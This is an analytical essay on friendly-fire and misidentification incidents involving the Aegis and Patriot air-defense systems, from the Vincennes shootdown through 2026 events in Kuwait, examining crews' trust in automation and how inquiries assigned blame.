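Crowe thought that the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the plane would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, the crew could have killed 290 people without making any mistake about the signal. But American ships did not automatically shoot down unidentified or even hostile aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, they challenged 150 aircraft, 125 of them Iranian military planes, and the investigation mentions no missile fired at any of them.

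### The descent that never happened

Aegis recorded the plane climbing continuously, and sailors on the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also saw it climb. Yet in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, Rogers heard that the plane was descending. This came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who repeated it over the internal network whenever he could and was shouting by the end. Three other sailors supported his account, though Crowe was unsure whether they had reached that view independently.

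Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure an attack is coming unconsciously distorts the evidence to match that expectation. Some of the crew's memories were unreliable. Several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and one said he had not been able to get the figure out of his mind. The plane did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea.

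Fogarty also thought a simpler explanation was possible. The coordinator may have called out the plane's distance, which really was shrinking, and his listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitudes. Or he may have mixed up the two figures on his own screen.

Rogers later offered a third explanation, involving the numbers the computers gave to aircraft. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the Sides numbered it 4131. When the two ships' computers exchanged data, the Vincennes adopted the Sides's number, and 4474 came to refer to an American Navy jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

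*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) supports Rogers. Dotterway, an Air Force captain studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, interviewed Rogers and plotted the speeds and altitudes that the crew remembered against the recorded data. The thesis concludes that the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than Fogarty believed.

Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link. But his timeline shows an operator on the Vincennes selecting track number 4474 for five seconds at 0952 and getting data on an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 360 knots at that point, yet the report that the Vincennes sent afterwards gave its speed as 445. The similarity between 445 and 448 is weaker evidence for Rogers than it looks, because the supervisor who remembered 445 knots also remembered an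 altitude of 7,800 feet, and both figures may have come from the falling wreckage.

Evans, whose critical account the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1993, objects that Rogers announced his intention to fire before the second aircraft could have appeared on the screen. Evans is right about the announcement, but Rogers then waited well over a minute before firing. The mix-up could have influenced him during that time, so the question remains open. If Rogers was right, somebody read the screen correctly but described the wrong aircraft.

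### Did the crew trust Aegis too much?

At least on altitude, the evidence from the Vincennes suggests too little trust in the computers, although people often cite the case as a warning against too much. Fogarty judged the system's performance excellent and concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

Rogers relied instead on the officer he had placed beside him as his air-defense adviser, and that officer relied on the petty officers reporting to him. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with the petty officers and found them reliable. Rogers did not usually consult the figures on his own console, because he thought his operators read them better. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) cites a Newsweek report that another senior officer in the room was uncomfortable with computers and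 used his screen to hold sticky notes.

The Navy's practice of having people check one another also failed that day. Rogers had moved his best air-defense officer from the usual console to the seat next to his own, where the officer had to advise him and also talk to other ships by radio. A less experienced officer took over the console. According to the investigation, the information coordinator thought this officer was weak and began to act as a leader himself, so others followed the man who was making the false reports.

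The crew did rely too much on a machine to identify the plane. They accepted a signal that one device detected briefly and never again, while the main system consistently showed a civilian code.

The clearest case of over-trust in Aegis occurred on a different ship, the Sides. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, had much the same information as Rogers through the data link. He saw a slow, climbing aircraft that emitted no radar signals, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. He ordered his crew to aim a missile radar at it, which usually made Iranian military planes turn back. This one kept going, as an airliner would, since airliners cannot detect such a radar. Carlson judged it no threat. He was astonished to hear that Rogers intended to shoot. But he told Evans that he then thought of the cruiser's Aegis system and its intelligence team and decided that Rogers must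 know something he didn't.

Carlson said nothing. Some of his sailors had recognized the aircraft's code as a pilgrim flight's, and two of them said they had reported this to the officer directing the ship's defenses, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson later accepted some responsibility.

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from Bahrain, also deferred to the cruiser. He had no data link to check its report, and Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among Less's reasons for agreeing to the engagement. If Less or Carlson had been more skeptical of the ship's equipment, one of them might have asked whether the plane was an F-14.

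### The display and its designers

Ding argues that the inquiry should have looked for causes earlier, in the development of Aegis. The Navy awarded RCA the main contract in 1969, and the company built the system by the waterfall method, in which engineers write a complete specification, build to it and test the result with users near the end, when changes are expensive. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, told Ding that the Navy reviewed the software specification in one meeting of a few hours.

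In the mid-1970s Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalls screaming at his boss about it, but he lost the argument. An operator on the Vincennes therefore had to compare two altitudes taken at different times to tell whether a plane was climbing or descending. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude.

This weakens the main criticism of the air-defense adviser. General Crist, Fogarty's immediate superior, wrote that a quick look at the console would have shown the adviser that the plane was climbing. But a quick look would have shown only one altitude, and to recognize a climb he had to remember an earlier one during a gunfight, while other people shouted at him. Although the display made the mistake easy, a careful officer would still have noticed that 12,000 feet was an odd altitude for a plane that had supposedly been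 diving from 11,000.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a report on Aegis testing three weeks after the shootdown. Its staff had finished their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight did not shape the answers. The report described tests done on land, without real missile firings, and with a different version of the system from the one the Navy deployed. In some trials the crews could guess when a threat would come and from which direction, so those trials could not show how people would read the screens when they did not know what to expect.

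Ding counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the official report and none to RCA. The investigators did consider design, though. Fogarty recommended putting altitude on the large screens and making the query set follow the selected aircraft, which would have prevented the false F-14 signal. Crowe wanted the screens to say "ascending" or "descending", which is close to what Jaffe had asked for more than a decade earlier. Both men treated these changes as future improvements and did not ask who had been responsible for the original design.

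### How much did the Stark weigh on Rogers?

Fogarty listed the Stark among the main reasons for Rogers's decision to fire. He also wrote that human factors had affected the crew, "not the least of which was the thought of the Stark incident". That is direct evidence, but it is Fogarty's opinion. The report separately lists the considerations Rogers himself remembered, including the F-14s' recent move to Bandar Abbas, the unanswered warnings, the holiday-weekend intelligence alert and the reported descent. The Stark is not among them, although the censors blacked out one item.

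Rogers also didn't act quite like a captain desperate not to be caught off guard like Brindel. His adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers let the plane come to about half that distance because it was not emitting any radar signals. Fogarty praised him for the delay.

The attack on the Stark probably made it harder for Rogers to let an unknown aircraft come any closer, but it cannot explain his decision by itself, because Carlson worked under the same rules and knew the same history.

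Rogers did have warnings sent to the aircraft, a step the Stark's crew had left too late. By Cox's count, the Vincennes sent seven on the military distress frequency and three on the civilian one. According to Evans, the Navy later reported to the international civil aviation authority that only one transmission was clear enough that no other aircraft could have thought it was meant for them. The Sides sent that transmission 40 seconds before the launch. Some of the cruiser's military-frequency warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them would have been unlikely to think they meant him. The pilot was also busy with two sets of air traffic controllers and probably was not listening to the distress frequency. The crew took his silence as a sign of hostility, though a busy airline pilot would also have been silent.

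Warnings could also endanger aircraft. On 8 June the USS Halyburton told a British Airways flight landing in Dubai to turn, and the pilot obeyed and narrowly missed another airliner. Dubai's controllers protested, and the American embassy apologized. Warning an aircraft was still far safer than shooting at it, but ships following the Stark's lesson to call early and often needed a way to make clear which aircraft they were calling.

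### The gunfight

Evans places the real error before Flight 655 took off. The Vincennes had gone to investigate gunboats that were bothering merchant ships. Rogers's superiors ordered the ship back, but he turned north again at full speed after the boats fired near its helicopter. The pilot had flown closer to the boats than his orders allowed. Rogers crossed into Iranian waters at about 0940. At 0941 he received permission to fire on the boats, and the ship's data show that they turned towards him at 0942.

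Cox agrees that the Vincennes entered Iranian waters against standing orders, and adds that Less did not know where the ship was when he gave permission. Carlson's crew already called the cruiser "Robocruiser" because Rogers had handled it so aggressively a month before.

Fogarty judged Rogers less harshly, finding that the boats had fired on the Americans and that Rogers had applied the rules correctly to both fights. But Evans has a good point about time. Fogarty and Crowe excused much of what happened in the air because Rogers had only minutes to decide while fighting on the surface, and he was partly responsible for the surface fight. If he had stayed farther south, he would have had more time to look at the aircraft and fewer reasons to connect it with an attack. As with the Stark, the most important decision may have had little to do with trust in a machine.

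### A withdrawn censure and a medal

The first public account blamed the airliner. Crowe said it was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these statements with Fogarty's findings and shows that all three were wrong.

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no action against anyone. Crist approved most of the report but sent the air-defense adviser a "non-punitive letter of censure" for passing on information without checking it. Crowe asked that the letter be withdrawn. He did not think the officer was culpable, and he pointed out that such a letter is supposed to be a private lesson that doesn't affect a career, which was impossible with so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed, and the letter was withdrawn two weeks after it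 was issued.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Carlucci told reporters that the question was whether the crew's mistakes were critical and came from negligence, not whether the crew had made any. He and Crowe laid much of the responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Evans asks how the pilot or the controllers could have known about the battle.

Rogers stayed in command and received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. Evans adds that other key officers also received medals and that everyone aboard the Vincennes and the frigate that fought beside it received combat ribbons.

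The Stark's officers lost their careers after failing to fire on a real attacker, while the captain of the Vincennes received a medal after shooting down an airliner. The two cases suggest that firing was safer for a captain's career, though they are only loosely comparable. The Stark's watch had neglected simple precautions, while the Vincennes team had tried to warn the plane and had misunderstood what it was seeing. It may also have mattered that the Stark's dead were American sailors and the airliner's dead were mostly foreigners with no voice in the inquiry.

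Public criticism of Rogers continued for years. Carlson attacked his account in print, and Newsweek ran a 1992 cover story headlined "Sea of Lies". Crowe, called back before Congress, confirmed that the ship had been in Iranian waters and said he had found no "malperformance of a criminal nature". This was a much weaker defense than his 1988 statement that Rogers had done what the nation expected of him.

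### Two Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

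In the first case, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The rules allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defense. Ding reports that the British inquiry found the crew had about a minute to decide. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for this kind of missile, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. The system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones also worked poorly, as training exercises had shown before the war.

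It is unclear whether the battery was in automatic mode. Hawley writes that the order that followed let Patriot "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that it was. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot. Since the F/A-18 shot was automatic, the Tornado shot is more likely to have been one of these, and the minute available for a decision is consistent with that. If so, the approval offered little protection, because the person giving it had little information besides the machine's own label.

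### Launchers on standby

Commanders reacted to the Tornado by changing how the batteries fired.

| Period | Patriot's firing arrangements |
|---|---|
| Until the Tornado shootdown | Official guidance makes automatic mode the default; batteries may fire in self-defense |
| Between the two shootdowns | The system stays in automatic mode, but crews keep the launchers on standby until ordered otherwise |
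| After the F/A-18 shootdown | Batteries may fire only when the Air Force specifically authorizes it, even in self-defense |

The order to keep launchers on standby was a partial move towards distrust of the automatic system. It placed the human check awkwardly, between the automatic decision to fire and the launch itself.

A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 after interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Ding explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when several of them worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks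 that the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

The missile was searching for a target that did not exist. Patriot's newest interceptors switch on their own radar seekers as they approach, and this one's seeker detected the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

The director may therefore have trusted automatic firing less than the commanders who first relied on it. He had the launchers on standby and wanted time to prepare, but he was wrong about what the system would do next. An extra safeguard had turned an ordinary preparatory order into an order to fire.

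The larger change came afterwards, when the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, took away their authority to fire on their own. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. The Iraqis happened to have no more missiles to fire. If one had got through, too little trust would have caused the missed engagement, but the crew would not have made that decision. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

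An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the Army board that recommended reprimanding the tactical director thought there had been enough evidence to abort this one. Hawley does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand, and he mentions no recommended penalty for the crew that shot down the Tornado. He objected to the reprimand because both crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do. His objection is persuasive about the launch but less clearly so about the abort, since even a well-drilled officer who has just realized that a missile is on its way can look at the screen again. But the director had not intended to launch anything, and he had to work out what was happening before he could stop the missile.

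### Training or design?

Hawley investigated the shootdowns for the Army and was not surprised by them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training, on the theory that a more automated system needed less skill. Hawley believes it needs more, because a crew that supervises an automatic weapon mostly watches and then has to understand a complicated failure within seconds, whereas a crew that works a weapon by hand practices all day. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

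The crews' limited training consisted largely of rote drills. They learned to carry out procedures quickly and earn their certificates, but not when the system tended to be wrong, so they had no particular reason to doubt it in March 2003. Hawley had warned about most of this in an unpublished 1992 paper. A senior technician from the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

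The Army taught crews how to question the system's labels and accepted that these could be wrong. But it did not lengthen training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

Ding accepts that the crews were inexperienced but doubts that better ones would have done much better. With poor identification data and about a minute to act, even an expert would have had little reason to overrule the machine. He thinks it mattered more that Raytheon, the main contractor, developed Patriot's software without having operators test it until the design was nearly complete. Hawley himself told Ding about an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

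Ding seems to have the better case on the Tornado, since the Patriot crew saw what looked like a missile and had no good way to tell that it was an aircraft. Training would have helped more in the F/A-18 shootdown, because a director who thoroughly understood automatic mode would have known that readying a launcher meant firing it, though a better system would also have warned him.

### Army habits and Navy habits

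Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that crews used Patriot and Aegis differently because of the organizations that operated them. The Army trained its Patriot crews in a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", while the Navy told its Aegis sailors that identification was ultimately their job.

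Both services killed people they had not meant to kill. The authors conclude that neither policy is safe in itself and that an organization should match its rules to what its technology can do.

The comparison is useful, but the evidence for the Navy half is weaker. Much of it comes from the 1991 training manual, which appeared three years after the shootdown and so cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned. The crew's testimony also suggests a fault other than distrust of the machine, since the adviser ignored his console because he trusted the men reporting to him. Officers may come to rely too readily on whatever their service teaches them to trust, whether that is a machine or human judgment, including other people's.

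The comparison is stronger on who decides how much to trust the system. Rogers had considerable freedom on the Vincennes. He had chosen where his officers sat and whom he would listen to, and he turned the firing key himself. A Patriot crew in 2003 had far less freedom, because Army guidance set the default mode, commanders put the launchers on standby, and after the second shootdown the Air Force decided whether the battery could fire.

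## Inquiries that shared out the blame or assigned none

Admiral Crowe cleared the captain of the Vincennes, but this was a single case of an admiral defending a captain, and the Navy had its own reputation to protect. More recent incidents also test the strong claim that someone always blames the operator. In December 2024 a cruiser shot down an American jet, and investigators found fault at almost every level of the carrier group. In March 2026 a drone that no radar had detected killed six soldiers in Kuwait, and the Army's investigators blamed nobody.

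### The cruiser that shot at its own jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it, and both survived. The second missile passed a plane-length or two behind another jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

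The Gettysburg, like the Vincennes, had the Aegis system, and it ran air defense for the carrier group. Hours earlier, the group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The Houthis had fired back with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The Gettysburg's watch mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles. A year later, the Navy released a 152-page investigation with large parts blacked out.

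A ship can recognize a friendly jet electronically in two main ways. It can query the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, or receive the position and identity the jet broadcasts over a data link called Link 16. Both had been unreliable on the Gettysburg for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes sailors' reports of stale IFF returns and coded replies that never appeared on the screen. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account of the ship's identification systems breaking down 11 times a day on average. Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shots, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

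Other sources of information were weak at the same moment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes how the ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, the radar plane overhead had a fault of its own, and the watch was changing shifts. (The same article states that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to square with its own list.)

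The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was failing. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that it and Link 16 were working, one of the clearest descriptions of over-trust in these inquiries. The sailors trusted the apparent lack of a friendly reply from the jets, so the jets looked hostile.

A missing reply is stronger evidence of an enemy missile when friendly replies get through more reliably. Enemy missiles never reply. If a healthy system displays the replies of 99 in 100 friendly jets, a missing reply is 100 times as likely with a missile as with a friendly jet. If faults reduce that to 80 in 100, it is only five times as likely. These figures are made up, but they show how a crew that didn't know about the faults could mistake weak evidence for near-proof.

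Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, argued before the report came out that the crew could not have known how bad the ship's equipment was. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he wrote that the Aegis software aboard had three serious faults, which left identification messages stuck inside the system, and that nobody had told the crew about them. Aegis will not fire at a contact that has returned a valid friendly code, so a stuck reply removed the last automatic safeguard.

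Eyer's own account casts doubt on his claim that these faults made the shootdown inevitable. He reports that one operator received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar. Another recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck. Either operator could have called out what they had found. Eyer relied on unnamed informants, though Navy officials later confirmed part of his case. One told reporters that the IFF trouble existed "across the board", not just on cruisers, and another put spending on Aegis corrections since the incident at more than $55 million.

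The Gettysburg's crew had also had little training with the carrier group, having spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the group to two days because it was short of refueling ships. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that night's strikes, and those on watch wrongly believed that all the friendly jets had landed. The captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised when commanders reassigned strike jets to air defense, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

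### Blame for everyone, most of it for the captain

Investigators still blamed the captain more than anyone else. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), and found that he had a poor grasp of what was happening. The War Zone quotes them as finding that he had "the ability to have understood and mitigated both" the faulty identification systems and the crew's poor proficiency.

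The machine's failures thus became part of the case against the captain. Blaming him seems fair for the faults his sailors kept seeing and did not properly report, but it is harder to defend for software defects found across the fleet, which he could not have repaired and may not have been able to see.

Investigators also found some fault up and down the chain of command, including too much reliance on the ship's technology. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), they concluded that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. They thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. The group's battle watch captain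 could have ordered a cease-fire but did not do so for almost five minutes, even though a voice on the radio had said, "Stop shooting at us." Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also blamed himself, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the group.

This only partly fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. The captain took the largest share of the blame for a system he did not fully control, but the investigators also documented the equipment faults in detail, and a senior officer accepted some responsibility in writing.

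The Navy has kept the penalties secret. Hodges handed over command on 30 January 2025. Some press accounts say the Navy "relieved" him, which can mislead civilians because the Navy uses that word whenever one captain takes over from another. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) does not mention the shootdown, and officials quoted in *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) called the handover routine and on schedule. Eyer assumed the captain's career was over regardless.

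U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only "accountability actions", and a senior officer told reporters that he felt no obligation to publish them. The Truman hit a merchant ship seven weeks after the shootdown, and in that case the Navy publicly relieved the carrier's captain.

Accounts of the shootdown reached social media, and investigators explained that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat and "there seemed to be a lack of accountability".

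The Gettysburg case does not refute the strong claim, because nearly everyone close to the decision received some blame. But it is not good evidence of a double bind, because investigators faulted people for failing to pass on what some of them knew. Shouting that the contact was a friendly jet would not have meant relying too much on the machine or leaving the ship open to attack.

### A drone nobody saw

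On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial seaport in Kuwait. It killed six Army reservists and wounded dozens of other service members. The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 an "all clear" came over the port's loudspeaker, and they took off their helmets and other protective gear. About 20 minutes later the drone came through the command post's roof.

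According to the Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the Army's investigators found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded. They concluded that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent casualties. Their file is nearly 400 pages long, with more than 50 pages completely blank. In the readable parts, they recommend commendations but no discipline. ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) also reports that the investigators blamed no one and did not call for anyone to be held accountable.

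Many survivors disagreed. The Associated Press interviewed 13 soldiers, mostly officers, who had held responsible positions at the port or knew about the high-level briefings before the attack. Before the war, commanders had moved the soldiers' operations center to the port from a nearby Army base, Camp Arifjan, to spread out forces that Iran might target. The building had wooden sides, and many of the wounded said commanders had received warnings that it was vulnerable to drones. Officers said two generals, John Hinson and Clint Barnes, carried out the move despite knowing that the port had no defenses against drones and that an attack was increasingly likely. The generals were following orders from higher commands.

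The Army replied that all US bases in Kuwait had "layered defense capabilities" against missiles and drones. Even if that was true of the country as a whole, those defenses may have done little to protect one seaport. Soldiers also complained of too few medical resources, but an official told the Associated Press that the port had six medical personnel for 165 soldiers, twice as many as a rifle company would normally get. ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026) describes the survivors' accounts as often sharply at odds with the Army's.

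The investigators assigned no blame, but that does not show that no one was at fault. An official quoted in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) said they set out to establish facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of investigation. The official added that the Army would have reconsidered its approach if they had come across malfeasance. So they might have noticed flagrant wrongdoing, but they were not asking whether the move to the port was negligent. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, filed a whistleblower complaint with Congress and asked for an investigation from outside the military.

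Still, the people who ran the air defenses seem to have escaped official blame and most public blame. The survivors were angry at generals and the Pentagon. Port Shuaiba is therefore an exception to the strong claim that operators are blamed whichever way they choose, but a weak one, because an operator with an empty screen had no choice to make about the drone.

### Does a silent machine protect the operator?

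At Port Shuaiba the machine gave operators nothing to trust or distrust, but the other cases don't suggest that this is the main reason operators escape blame. Aegis gave the Vincennes crew plenty of correct data, which they misread or ignored, and Crowe excused them. Patriot gave its crew a wrong label for the Tornado, and there is no record that anyone recommended a penalty for them either.

Investigators have also cleared people who fired on their own side when no automated defense was involved. On 23 March 2003, the day of the Tornado shootdown, an American A-10 attack plane fired on a company of US Marines in Iraq. Investigators concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). The investigators pointed to poor communications and a battle plan that had changed during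 the fighting.

The machine at Port Shuaiba may also have provided some information. Someone decided it was safe to announce the all-clear. If that person relied on an empty radar screen, they trusted the lack of a warning, as the Gettysburg's watch did, which would have been an error of omission. Investigators looking into fault would have had to ask what the announcement was based on and whether the radar could be expected to detect a drone of this kind.

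### Tower 22 and the Kuwaiti shootdowns

On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers and wounded dozens at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites two officials who said the next day that an American drone had been returning to the base as the enemy drone flew in at low altitude. The defenders may have confused the two, and they did not try to shoot the attacker down.

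If this is right, the Tower 22 crew made almost the reverse of the Gettysburg crew's mistake. They took an enemy drone for a friendly one they were expecting, while the Gettysburg's crew took friendly jets for enemies they were expecting. A crew that fired at every unidentified drone near Tower 22 would eventually have destroyed a friendly one, although losing a drone is much less serious than losing a pilot.

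But both officials were anonymous and were describing preliminary accounts a day after the attack. Within days, other press reports gave a different explanation, that the drone had probably flown too low for the base's sensors to detect. If so, nobody misidentified it, and Tower 22 looks more like Port Shuaiba. The early account is too weak to support a finding that the operators over-trusted or under-trusted their equipment.

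Even less is clear about the three American F-15E fighters that Kuwaiti forces shot down on 2 March 2026, the day after the attack on Port Shuaiba. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean missile batteries, guns or fighter jets. *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (CBS News, 2026) confirms that the losses were friendly fire. Neither account identifies the weapon or anyone held responsible.

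There is no direct evidence that the Kuwaitis fired too readily because a drone had got through the day before, though the dates fit and people have drawn a similar link between the Stark and the Vincennes. It is also not known what fired, so it isn't possible to say whether an automated system was involved.

Toropin also reports that in December 2026, after an American aircraft brought down an American F-16, the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term suggests that somebody chose the wrong target, so it would poorly describe the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, in which nobody chose to shoot at the F/A-18.

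### Two judgments that proved right

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was protecting the American battleship Missouri off Kuwait. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, in charge of the destroyer's air defense, saw a fast contact coming off the coast. American A-6 attack jets had been returning along the same route at similar speeds, often without sending identification replies, and the radar he was watching did not show height. Riley felt almost at once that the contact was a missile, though he could not explain why. In under two minutes the ship fired its own missiles and destroyed the contact, an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile.

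Nobody aboard was certain of that until hours later. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied the episode, suggested that Riley had unconsciously noticed the contact appearing farther from the coast than the jets usually did. The missile flew lower than the jets, so the radar took longer to pick it out from the land behind it. If Klein is right, Riley used the radar well without any label.

He turned out to be right, but he had no positive identification, he knew that friendly jets used the route, and he could not give a reason for his belief. If the contact had been an A-6, investigators could easily have criticized him on those grounds.

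During the same attack, the Phalanx gun on an American frigate, the USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at a cloud of chaff that the Missouri had released as a decoy. A few rounds hit the battleship but killed nobody. The Stark's captain had worried about the same kind of accident, though involving aircraft.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is famous for holding back. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a center that received warnings from a new network of satellites. The computers reported the launch of one American nuclear missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. (He could not launch anything himself, and the satellites were part of a warning system, not an automated defense.)

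In later interviews Petrov said he had judged the alarm false because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he considered the satellite system unfinished, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He put his chances of being right at about even. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov's superiors praised him at first but later reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. He believed they could not reward him without embarrassing the people who had built the system. The strong claim covers only decisions that end badly, but Petrov was reprimanded, though only for paperwork, after one that ended well.

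### The cases side by side

| Case | What the automation showed | What the crew did | Finding of fault | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missile launches, all false | Reported a false alarm | For record-keeping only | Reprimand |
| USS Stark, 1987 | An approaching jet, labelled as friendly | Warned it too late and never fired | Captain and two other officers | Two reprimands and an admonition |
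| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing plane with a civilian code, plus one stray military signal | Shot down an airliner | Errors, but no culpable conduct | None; one letter of censure withdrawn |
| HMS Gloucester, 1991 | A fast contact with no identification | Shot down an Iraqi missile | None | None |
| Patriot, 2003 | A jet labelled as a missile; later, a missile that did not exist | Shot down two friendly jets | Officer who did not abort the second shot | Reprimand recommended |
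| Tower 22, 2024 | Disputed: a drone mistaken for a friendly one, or nothing | Did not fire | None in early accounts | None in early accounts |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly jets marked "unknown" | Shot down one jet and nearly hit another | Captain most of all, and others up the chain | Secret |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Nothing | Could not respond | None, but investigators were not looking for wrongdoing | None recommended |
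| Kuwait F-15Es, 2026 | Unclear | Shot down three friendly jets | Unclear | Unclear |

Only two of the nine rows describe a judgment that proved right, and both are included because they were remarkable enough for people to retell. Ordinary successes are much more common. Air Force Times cites a chart in the Gettysburg investigation that shows more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage Navy forces since October 2023. The crews that dealt with those attacks also had to decide whether to trust their equipment, and most never had to explain their decisions to investigators.

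Suppose that crews accept a system's label 1,000 times and the label is right 990 times. Inquiries will examine the ten failures and find in each that the crew trusted a machine that was wrong. The reports will leave out the other 990 encounters, in some of which a more suspicious crew might have hesitated and lost the ship, so someone who read only the reports would conclude that crews should trust the machine less. Inquiries also overlook restraint that turned out to be right. The 330 Iraqi flights before the attack on the Stark were harmless to American ships, and no inquiry praised the crews who had held their fire.

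Cases where a crew correctly held fire are especially hard to find because, unlike interceptions, they leave no wreckage. The third jet that the Gettysburg targeted flew on, and it gets about a sentence in press coverage of the investigation. It would be useful to know why the crew did not shoot. Somebody may have recognized the jet, or the alarm over the first two may have reached the ship in time.

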